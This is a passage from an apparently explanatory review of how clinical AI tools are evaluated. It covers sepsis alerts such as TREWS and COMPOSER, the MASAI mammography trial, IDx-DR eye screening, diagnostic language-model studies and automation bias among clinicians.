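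The tests at the four health systems have two further weaknesses. The analysis left out between 10% and 30% of septic patients because they met the criteria within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. The alerts were also live, so an alert could have led a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that then made the patient count as septic. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk but note that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch. Dutta and colleagues avoided this risk by hiding the scores.

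All three groups used Sepsis-3 as the reference standard, which counts a patient as septic only if somebody suspected an infection. None of them could therefore measure how often the model finds sepsis that clinicians would never have recognised.

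## Sepsis alerts in hospitals and patient deaths

Hospitals buy sepsis alerts in the hope that fewer patients will die, but a model's AUC doesn't measure its effect on deaths. To measure that effect, researchers have to follow patients whose doctors and nurses saw the alerts. The best-known study of this kind evaluated TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), which grew out of TREWScore.

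### TREWS and the doctors who answered quickly

Johns Hopkins ran TREWS at five hospitals in the Maryland and Washington area. When TREWS flags a patient, a doctor or another senior clinician can open the alert, look at its analysis and record whether she thinks the patient has sepsis. Recording either answer counts as evaluating the alert, and answering yes counts as confirming it.

Clinicians used TREWS far more than most such tools. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covered 469,419 hospital encounters from April 2018 to March 2020. TREWS flagged 6.7% of them and caught 82% of the 9,805 sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours, whereas users of earlier systems typically responded to 6% to 45%. They confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

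In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported on deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics, out of 590,736 patients it had monitored, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026). Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours died in hospital less often than the others. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives the adjusted difference as 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or 18.7% in relative terms. These figures imply a mortality of about 17.6% without prompt confirmation and 14.3% with it, or one fewer death for every 30 patients.

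But all 6,877 patients had an alert. Adams and colleagues compared patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly with those whose alerts were confirmed slowly or not at all. The figure therefore doesn't compare hospitals with TREWS to hospitals without it, or TREWS to an older alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes one such alert, a rule-based pop-up that one hospital had used before TREWS.

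Patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly may have been more likely to survive anyway, because the things that slow a doctor's response also affect survival. This is a form of confounding. For example, a woman with a fever, low blood pressure and an obvious chest infection might trigger an alert at ten in the morning, and a doctor might confirm it within minutes. Another patient, with no fever and three other acute problems, might trigger one at two in the morning, when the doctor on duty is looking after a full department and dismisses the alert or never gets to it. If he dies, the delay may have contributed, but he was also harder to diagnose, probably harder to treat, and in a busier department.

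Henry and colleagues' data suggest that this happened. Among septic patients who later needed a substantial course of antibiotics, clinicians were more likely to dismiss the alert if the patient lacked key symptoms of sepsis or was severely ill in other ways, or if the alert came in the evening or at night. They were also slower to evaluate alerts when there had been many in the previous 24 hours. One pattern works in the other direction, since clinicians more often dismissed alerts for younger patients, who usually have a better chance of surviving.

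Researchers' labels for sepsis may add to the problem because they usually depend on treatment for infection. If a doctor confirms an alert for a mildly ill patient, the patient will get antibiotics, count as septic and probably survive. If the doctor dismisses the alert and the patient recovers untreated, he never enters the study. Prompt confirmation could then look beneficial even if it saved nobody.

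Adams and colleagues adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, and they call the result an association rather than a proven effect. Roy Adams, who specialises in causal inference, told Freethink that a broad team of experts had tried to control for as many factors as possible. The Freethink article, *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, also mentions that a small or overwhelmed care team is hard to control for.

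Henry and colleagues' data supply a better defence. Of the patient characteristics they examined, only age was significantly associated with whether clinicians *evaluated* an alert promptly. The clinician mattered most. Those in emergency departments, and those who had recently used TREWS, were about 22% more likely to respond in time. If speed depends mainly on who is on duty, the comparison is closer to a random one. But the mortality figure is for prompt *confirmation*, which did depend on the patient.

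Antibiotic timing gives some idea of how much this matters. Septic patients with a promptly confirmed alert had antibiotics ordered 1.85 hours sooner, at the median, than those whose alerts clinicians dismissed or left unevaluated. Patients whose alert was promptly evaluated, whether or not the clinician confirmed it, had them ordered 1.12 hours sooner than the rest. Some of the gap between 1.85 and 1.12 is real, because a doctor who wrongly dismisses an alert delays treatment, but some probably reflects easier patients. TREWS may well have saved lives, but 3.3 points more likely overstates the benefit than understates it. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* goes too far in citing the result as evidence that such an alert "can meaningfully impact patients' outcomes".

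### COMPOSER and patients it won't score

Researchers at the University of California San Diego ran a before-and-after study of COMPOSER, a neural network that can also return no score. This design avoids grouping patients by how quickly their doctors responded to alerts.

Most sepsis models will produce a number for any patient, including one with half her blood tests missing or a heart rate that somebody mistyped. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, built COMPOSER to screen out such cases before scoring them:

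1. An encoder compresses the patient's measurements, and the times at which staff took them, into a shorter list of numbers. Training makes this list less sensitive to missing values and to one hospital's habits of testing.
2. The software compares the list with two stored collections from the training data, one from septic patients and one from patients without sepsis.
3. If the new patient doesn't resemble the stored examples closely enough, the software labels her "indeterminate" and stops.
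4. If she does, a second network calculates her risk of sepsis.

The method behind the comparison is called conformal prediction. In its standard form, it measures how unusual each stored example is, does the same for the new patient, and works out how many of the examples are at least as unusual as she is:

$$p = \frac{\text{stored examples at least as unusual as the new patient} + 1}{\text{all stored examples} + 1}$$

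If nine of 999 stored examples are at least as unusual as the patient, $p$ is 10/1,000, or 0.01. This is below a cutoff of 0.05, so the software would not score her.

On past records from two health systems, COMPOSER rejected about 20% of the prediction windows of patients without sepsis and 8% of those of septic patients instead of scoring them. Few septic patients had every window rejected. In intensive care at the hospital that had supplied no training data, it raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, against 0.296 for a simpler neural network. Its positive predictive value was only slightly higher (24.3% against 23.0%), which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop in false alarms unless alarms were counted differently for the two measures.

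Labelling unusual patients "indeterminate" instead of scoring them is useful in a source you might defer to, because it shows where the source's competence may end. But the test only detects patients who differ from the training data, and a patient who resembles that data can still get the wrong score. Shashikumar and colleagues also admit that it isn't obvious how to treat an "indeterminate" patient differently from one with a low score.

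Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues switched on COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022 and reported the results in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024). The alert went to nurses, who could answer that they suspected no infection, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. The model sent no alert if staff had already begun the sepsis bundle, a standard set of steps that includes lactate tests, blood cultures, antibiotics and fluids. Each nurse saw fewer than two alerts a month, and nurses chose to notify a doctor in response to over half of the alerts.

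Hospital deaths among septic patients fell from 10.3% in the 705 days before COMPOSER was switched on to 9.5% in the 145 days after. With this many patients, a fall of 0.8 percentage points could easily be chance. Boussina and colleagues' headline result, a reduction of 1.9 points, compares the 9.5% with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted would have died without COMPOSER (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). They fitted the model to the earlier period, allowing for season, COVID-19, how busy the departments were and how ill the patients were. Its prediction was 1.1 points above the earlier death rate, so more than half of the estimated benefit is a predicted rise in deaths that didn't happen.

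That may be right, since the second period ran from December to April and sepsis tends to be deadlier in winter. Still, the number of patients counted as septic rose from about 7.2 a day to 7.9, while deaths among them stayed at roughly three every four days. Winter could explain the extra patients, but so could the alert if it led staff to order more cultures and antibiotics, because Boussina and colleagues' definition of sepsis required both. The count would then have included more mild cases, which would have lowered the death rate. However, the median SOFA score and lactate level at the onset of sepsis were the same in both periods, which is evidence against this explanation.

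Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites, the one serving poorer patients. The proportion of patients who received the full sepsis bundle rose from 48.3% to 53.4%, which makes a benefit more believable. But the team also spent six months surveying and teaching the nurses and adjusting the alert, and no department had the surveys and teaching without the software for comparison. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show causation, and that they didn't check whether the alert harmed patients without sepsis, for example through needless antibiotics.

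### Randomised trials

Randomised trials deal with confounding by using chance to decide which patients' staff see an alert. Shimabukuro and colleagues ran an early one in 2017, testing a machine learning model with 142 patients, and reported lower mortality and shorter stays. But each group had only about 70 patients, so one death changes a group's mortality rate by 1.4 percentage points. The result does little more than justify a larger trial.

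In a trial with 598 emergency patients, the sepsis score appeared in the patient's record and a message went to a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. In a Thai hospital, a machine learning alert raised the share of septic patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median time fell by only four minutes. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews both trials and two non-randomised studies, and found effects on mortality only in the non-randomised studies.

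The alerts may still save some patients. A trial would need about 4,000 septic patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 11.4% to 9.5%, and it would need more if it randomised wards instead of individuals. The Thai trial had 574 patients in total. Few groups have looked at outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only three of 11 machine learning studies went beyond measuring accuracy.

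SCREEN is the trial large enough to provide evidence about deaths, and it tested a simple rule rather than machine learning. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi and colleagues (2024) used an alert based on qSOFA, which gives a point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. The software first calculated the alerts without showing them to staff on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. Every two months, five more wards, in random order, began showing them. This stepped-wedge design gives every ward the alert eventually while keeping some wards for comparison until near the end.

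Solomon (2024) reports in the HealthDay article *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* that screening reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days. The analysis included 60,055 patients, 29,442 of whom were screened. Staff who saw an alert were also more likely to test lactate and order intravenous fluids, according to the article.

Besides being randomised, SCREEN improves on the TREWS and COMPOSER studies by counting deaths among everyone admitted to the wards, so decisions to order a culture could not change who was in the analysis. Its main weakness is that more wards had the alert later in the trial, which ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the researchers had to use statistical methods to separate the alert's effect from the pandemic's. Veeva's *Electronic Early Notification of Sepsis in Hospitalized Ward Patients* specifies that the trial also excluded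 intensive care and emergency departments, where most machine learning alerts have run.

SCREEN strengthened the case that sepsis alerts reduce deaths, which had looked weak. The 2020 review *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments* found no high-quality study that showed a difference in mortality. A 2024 meta-analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, found lower mortality with alerts, but it also found signs of publication bias in the results on how quickly patients got antibiotics. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* warns that screening may increase antibiotic use and with it the risk of resistant infections.

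### What US regulators have authorised

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised sepsis software without requiring proof that it saves lives. In 2024 it authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, through its route for new kinds of device. ImmunoScore uses up to 22 items, including blood markers of sepsis, to place a patient in one of four risk categories. It gives a single assessment, and only for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. The doctor's suspicion also seems to have influenced the scores of Epic's first model, though it was not an explicit starting point as it is for ImmunoScore.

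On 30 April 2026 the FDA cleared a sepsis flagging device from Bayesian Health, the company of Suchi Saria, a senior author of the TREWS studies (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, 2026). The device is a commercial product derived from TREWS. Bayesian Health (2026) calls it the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to get such clearance. It monitors every adult in the hospital, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis.

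Innolitics (2026) reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence, which covers 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. The device flagged 185 of 233 septic encounters (79.4%) and left 89.5% of the others unflagged. Only 11.7% of individual flags were correct. The company's target was a confidence interval entirely above 80% for each rate, but the interval for the share of septic encounters flagged started at 74.2%. The FDA considered the device's performance as a whole and still cleared it as "substantially equivalent" to ImmunoScore.

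In CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, company officials say the device detects sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The FDA figures don't establish this, because they count a flag as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after onset, and the device's inputs include medications and consultation orders, which can reflect a doctor's suspicion. Physicians also reviewed the records to decide which of the possible cases were septic, so the device's accuracy measures how well it agrees with doctors who had time to think. Like ImmunoScore, the device carries an instruction not to use it as the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis.

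### What a fall in deaths is evidence of

Even if alerts reduce deaths, SCREEN is a good reason not to conclude that the software judges sepsis better than the staff. Its three-item rule captures much less about sepsis than a doctor knows, and the machine learning model in the Thai trial was significantly more accurate than the same rule. In the 598-patient trial, patients in the alert group did better than patients under standard care, even though the alert came from Epic's model, which did poorly at Michigan.

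Sepsis alerts could save lives even if they are less accurate than clinicians, by getting a clinician to look again at a patient she had no particular reason to think about just then. A smoke alarm is worse than an adult at telling a fire from burnt toast, but it saves lives because it is on all night and somebody gets up to look. The value of sepsis alerts would then depend on who receives them, how many false ones came before, and whether the clinician has time to act. TREWS has a better record than Epic's system, and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) attributes much of this to the nurses and doctors who helped design TREWS, while warning that the two systems differ in too many ways for this to be the only cause.

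Cases where the software and clinicians disagree can show which has better judgement, and Henry and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. About 27% of the patients whose TREWS alerts clinicians evaluated had sepsis by the retrospective criteria. The share was 51% among patients whose alerts they confirmed and only about one in eight among those whose alerts they dismissed. A doctor who deferred to every alert would have been wrong about most of the patients whose alerts were dismissed, so the clinicians were adding information that the software lacked.

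Clinicians also made mistakes. They dismissed the alert for 712 of the 2,463 septic patients who were evaluated promptly and went on to need a substantial course of antibiotics. Some of those patients may not have had sepsis yet when the doctor looked. For others, the doctor wrongly dismissed a correct alert, and giving it more weight might have helped them. The one-in-eight figure may also be too low, because patients whose alerts doctors dismiss are less likely to get the treatment later used to classify patients as septic.

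A trial could test this directly. When a doctor dismissed an alert, researchers would randomly either let the decision stand or have a second doctor examine the patient afresh. If the second examinations saved lives, that would be evidence for taking an alert more seriously after a dismissal, though a doctor would still decide whom to treat.

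## Breast screening, eye screening and diagnostic language models

A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening had more than 100,000 participants, while the randomised trials of machine learning alerts for sepsis had a few hundred each. The Swedish trial also counted the cancers that screening missed, which few studies of diagnostic AI can do.

### Mammograms with one reader or two

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could identify which ones need a second reader. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports final groups of 53,043 women with AI-supported reading and 52,872 with standard double reading, who joined between April 2021 and December 2022.

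In the AI group, a commercial neural network called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read. In both groups, at least one radiologist read each examination, and radiologists decided which women to call back for more tests.

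In a trial, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. But some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, define these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

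HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, or about 82 women against 93. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance, and the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%. It therefore showed that AI-supported reading was "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than the agreed margin, but it did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

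For every 1,000 women, AI-supported reading found 1.4 extra cancers at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer came to light between that screen and the next. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced before the next screen. Some would have been found at that screen, and finding them earlier may have helped. Others might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes as a sign of real benefit. That may be right, although a harmless, slow-growing tumour can also fit this description. The next screening round should help settle the question, because if the software only found cancers sooner, fewer should remain in the AI group.

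The same uncertainty affects the trial's sensitivity, which was about 80% with AI and 74% without, because finding a cancer that would never have caused harm still raises sensitivity. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

MASAI compared radiologists who had the software with radiologists who didn't, so it is strong evidence for a way of organising the work but weak evidence that the software reads mammograms better than a radiologist. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, came closer to testing the software alone, because two radiologists and an AI system read the same mammograms independently (Dembrower et al., 2023). Relying on the AI's flags alone would have found 246 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists. But a flag from the AI only sent the examination to a meeting of radiologists, who decided whether to recall the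 woman.

Newer software doesn't necessarily catch more of the cancers that radiologists miss. In the retrospective study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a later version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had only one reader.

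### An eye test without a clinician

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy without needing a clinician to interpret the images. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. It often causes no symptoms until it is advanced, and early treatment can prevent much of the vision loss. Guidelines therefore recommend that people with diabetes have regular eye examinations, but many don't.

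A staff member at a family practice takes two photographs of each eye. The software checks their quality and flags any that need retaking. Separate detectors then check for signs of damage, such as tiny haemorrhages, and the software combines their findings into one of two results. Either the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or she doesn't and should be tested again in 12 months.

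Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and could fully analyse 819 of them. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance. For the reference standard, a specialist reading centre graded wider photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina, so the graders had much more information than the software.

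IDx-DR had to be accurate enough for one task, and this trial did not compare its performance with that of doctors. It was given more independence than the skin cancer classifiers that had beaten dermatologists in reader studies, even though no one had shown that it outperformed an ophthalmologist.

Several features of IDx-DR's task make mistakes less harmful. The software answers a single yes-or-no question about people who have diabetes and no known retinopathy. It works with one specified camera, so pictures taken in a clinic resemble those in the trial much more closely than two doctors' photos of a mole resemble each other. Both results also lead to a safe next step. If 100 of every 1,000 people tested have more than mild retinopathy, then at the trial's rates IDx-DR would catch 87 of them, miss 13, and refer 84 people who don't have it. Those 84 would get the eye examination that guidelines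 recommend for them anyway. The 13 would be due another test within a year, which is usually soon enough for a disease that progresses slowly. By contrast, a patient whom DERM wrongly discharges from the skin cancer pathway has no second test booked.

An ophthalmologist who examines a diabetic patient may also notice glaucoma or a tumour, but IDx-DR tests for neither. A negative result therefore does not mean that the patient's eyes are healthy.

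Later studies support the idea that the conditions of use matter as much as the algorithm, so a good result for one product with one camera is weak evidence about another product or camera. Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven retinopathy algorithms on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans and found sensitivities from 51% to 86%. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system in clinics in Thailand, where it rejected 21% of the images as too poor to grade, partly because nurses were taking photographs in unsuitable rooms.

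The best evidence that autonomous eye screening helps patients is that it gets more of them examined. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, to an AI eye test during their diabetes appointment or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. The AI didn't need to be better than a specialist to produce this result, because most of the referral group did not see one in that time. The trial did not measure whether fewer people lost their sight.

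### Language models and written cases

IDx-DR answers one question, whereas a large language model, a network trained to continue text, will produce an answer to any question about any patient, which makes a fair test hard to define. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that their system MAI-DxO solved up to 85.5% of diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 doctors averaged about 20%. But the journal tends to publish cases because they are unusual, and the doctors had to work without search engines, reference books or colleagues, which few doctors would do with such cases in practice.

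Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used ordinary patients' records as well as puzzles. They randomly chose 80 patients admitted through the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, and lost the data for one. They extracted each patient's notes from triage (the nurse's first assessment), the emergency doctor's evaluation, and admission to a ward or intensive care. OpenAI's o1 model and two internists each listed up to five possible diagnoses from the same text, and the internists couldn't question or examine the patients.

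Two other internists, both authors of the study, worked out the correct diagnosis from the whole record and graded the lists without knowing their source. The blinding seems to have worked, since each grader answered "can't tell" for more than 80% of the lists when asked to guess the source.

| Moment of the visit | o1 | First internist | Second internist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
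| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The percentages are the share of lists that contained the correct diagnosis or something very close. At triage, o1 met that standard for nine more of the 79 patients than the better internist did, and at admission for three more. *Science* published a version of the study in April 2026 with 76 patients and without "superhuman" in the title. The triage result hardly changed, at 67.1% for o1 and 50.0% to 55.3% for the doctors (epocrates).

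The triage notes included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis, and later notes included the emergency doctor's reasoning and the admitting doctor's assessment and plan. The internists read the same notes, so the comparison with them is fair. But the study can't show that o1 would have outperformed the treating doctors, because o1 partly relied on their thinking, much as SERA relied on doctors' notes to predict sepsis. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected to a press release that said o1 outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". The task was to give a second opinion. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues themselves note that emergency decisions are often less about the exact diagnosis than about who needs care first, where patients should go and what to do immediately.

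Their preprint also claimed "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment", which its own results don't support. An earlier version of the model, o1-preview, scored far higher than doctors on five written cases about managing patients (a median of 86% against 34%). But it was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses too dangerous to miss, and its lead on six diagnostic cases wasn't significant either.

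MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) had to gather the information itself. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o and placed it in a simulated hospital record system. A second language model played the patient, using the history doctors had recorded in a real case. MIRA could question the simulated patient, request examination findings, order tests, prescribe drugs and book surgery. It correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases. Four board-certified German physicians, who divided the same cases among them, scored 78.1%, and a separate group of four residents and two specialists scored 71.1%. Nature's press release, reproduced in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), mistakenly attributes the 78.1% to six physicians.

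The physicians had the same tools as MIRA and could chat with the same simulated patient for as long as they liked, but they had to tick blood tests individually instead of ordering the usual panels. They requested 28.3% of the blood tests in the original records, while MIRA requested 51.1%. MIRA's largest lead was on pancreatitis (95.2% against 78.6%), which doctors usually confirm with a blood test. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how tedious it was for the physicians to select each test. One referee, in the *Peer Review File, Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), thought the task was "optimized for an AI agent not a human".

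Another referee worried that the grader, a language model from the same family as MIRA, might have given higher scores to answers in MIRA's style. Ferber and colleagues responded to such concerns with a blinded check, in which a physician agreed with the automatic grader on 96.5% of 200 cases. They found no sign of bias towards MIRA in 37 patients with both a MIRA diagnosis and a human one, although 37 patients are too few to rule out a small bias.

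The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Every patient had one of eight diseases, and Ferber and colleagues kept only cases in which the emergency department's diagnosis at admission corresponded to the final one. The doctors who treated these patients had therefore reached essentially the right answer by admission. Because the cases were selected this way, they can't show how good those doctors were or whether MIRA would have corrected a real mistake. The selection also leaves out the patients who most need a second opinion, those whose first diagnosis was wrong.

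Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a system for conversations with patients. In a study by Liévin and colleagues, published in *Nature* alongside MIRA, AMIE and 21 primary care doctors each managed invented patients, played by actors, over several visits. Specialist doctors judged AMIE's management to be at least as good overall as the primary care doctors', and its treatments and tests more precise. AMIE also followed guidelines more closely, but this result was the most likely to favour it because the scenarios were designed around guidelines it could consult.

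Only one of these studies involved live patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues asked 100 adults to describe their problem to AMIE by text chat up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Beth Israel Deaconess clinic. A physician watched each conversation, ready to interrupt if it became unsafe, but never had to. The patients then saw a clinician as usual. Eight weeks later, the researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's record, and three evaluators graded the diagnoses and plans from AMIE and the clinicians without knowing which were whose.

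The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and in its top three in 75%. The evaluators found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. Of the language model studies, this one came closest to comparing a model with doctors working normally.

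Even this comparison was imperfect, because the clinicians had more information than AMIE. They could examine the patient and consult the health record, which AMIE could not, and they received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the visit. If AMIE's suggestions improved their answers, the study understated AMIE's advantage over clinicians working alone. The suggestions may also have influenced what clinicians wrote in the record, and therefore which diagnosis later counted as correct. The patients were also a selected group, since the clinic had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint.

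MIRA's cases also came from Beth Israel Deaconess, so one medical centre supplied the patients or records for the o1 study, the MIRA study and AMIE's clinic study, as well as the Boston intensive care records used in much sepsis research. The models were already old when the results appeared in 2026. Newer ones may well do better on the same cases, but they would still need testing at other centres, against doctors who can see their patients.

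The table compares the evidence for all three uses of AI.

| System | Task | Comparator | Reference standard | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transpara in MASAI | Deciding which mammograms get a second reader, and supporting the readers | Two radiologists without AI | Confirmed cancers, including those diagnosed after a clear screen | Randomised trial in live screening |
| IDx-DR | Detecting more than mild diabetic retinopathy | Accuracy targets set in advance; no clinicians | Reading centre's grades from more detailed images | Prospective accuracy study with patients |
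| o1 | Listing diagnoses from emergency notes | Two internists reading the same notes | Two other internists' review of the full record | Stored cases |
| MIRA | Questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and diagnosing | Four board-certified physicians, and a mixed group of six | Hospital's discharge diagnosis | Simulation based on stored cases |
| AMIE, multi-visit study | Managing illness over several visits | 21 primary care doctors | Specialists' ratings | Simulation with actors |
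| AMIE, clinic study | Taking a history and suggesting diagnoses before a visit | The patients' own clinicians, who had AMIE's transcript | Record after eight weeks, and blinded ratings | Prospective study with patients, no control group |

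## What happens when clinicians see the AI's answer

The clinicians in AMIE's clinic study had read its list of diagnoses before they saw their patients. Most doctors who use diagnostic AI will likewise see the software's answer before they decide. The patient's outcome then depends on how often the software is right and how well doctors can tell when it is wrong. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of such tools and found that the tools sometimes improve decisions and sometimes don't, often for unclear reasons.

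### Who gains from a skin classifier's help

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, asked 302 readers from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists or dermatology residents, to sort dermoscopic images into seven diagnostic categories. Each reader diagnosed an image alone, then got help from a neural network and could change the answer. When the help was a probability for each of the seven diagnoses, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Showing a single probability that the lesion was malignant, or a set of similar images with known diagnoses, made no difference. Getting a second look at the image probably explains little of the gain, because readers also got one with the two displays that didn't help.

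Less experienced readers gained more. They changed 26% of their diagnoses after seeing the network's probabilities, while experts with more than ten years' experience changed 15%. The experts gained about 13 percentage points on images they had been unsure about and nothing on images they had been confident about. The researchers treated quick answers as a sign of confidence. The expert group had only 15 readers, so its figures are rough, but Tschandl and colleagues suggest that a confident expert should ignore the software or not use it.

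*Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) pooled ten studies. With AI assistance, clinicians' sensitivity rose from 74.8% to 81.1% and their specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%. Among 1,000 lesions including 100 cancers, that would mean six more cancers caught and about 40 fewer false alarms. Sensitivity rose by 13 points and specificity by 11 among clinicians who weren't dermatologists, compared with about five and eight points among dermatologists. Most of the studies used stored images.

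The later review *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* mistakenly reports a much larger benefit than this, with AI assistance raising generalists' sensitivity from 64.6% to 92.5%. Those are Salinas and colleagues' figures for generalists working alone and AI working alone. A generalist might reach 92.5% by copying the software every time, but generalists in the assistance studies didn't do that.

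Tschandl and colleagues' study also has a reputation for showing that doctors and AI together outperform either alone. *Man, Machine, or Both?*, a commentary on AI in dermoscopy, cites it and concludes, "The machine did not win. The partnership did." The study's results support this for groups of doctors but not for individuals. On 600 of the images, the network's first choice was right 76.9% of the time, and the average reader with the network's help was almost exactly as accurate. Accuracy reached 81.0% only when the researchers combined the network's probabilities with several readers' answers.

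PanDerm, the newer skin model, gave a similar result. Yan and colleagues tested 41 clinicians, whose accuracy rose from 69% to 80% when they could see the model's probabilities. The least skilled clinicians gained the most, at 17%. PanDerm alone scored 81%, so the clinicians did not measurably improve on the model's accuracy.

AI assistance can also raise doctors' average accuracy and still leave patients with dark skin further behind. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2024) tested doctors on images of skin diseases on light and dark skin. According to The Hospitalist (2024), dermatologists diagnosed 38% correctly without help and primary care doctors 19%. AI support raised these figures to roughly 51% and 32%, relative gains of 33% and 69%, but both groups remained less accurate on dark skin. The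 experiment used two AI systems, and a later study by Xu and colleagues compares their effects on primary care doctors. The system that was right 84% of the time narrowed the gap between skin tones, while the one that was right 47% of the time widened it.

### When the advice is wrong

Tschandl and colleagues ran a second experiment with 155 readers to test what happens when the network fails. On some images the network had diagnosed correctly, they secretly swapped its probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. The median reader had gained 9.5 points with the real output but lost 6.3 points with the altered one. Readers at every level of experience, including experts, did worse than they had alone. A real network usually confuses lesions that look alike, so a random mistake should, if anything, have been easier to catch than a real one.

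This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But doctors also follow wrong advice from people. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the source of the advice makes a difference. The study gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but half the physicians were told that they came from an AI system and the other half that they came from an experienced radiologist.

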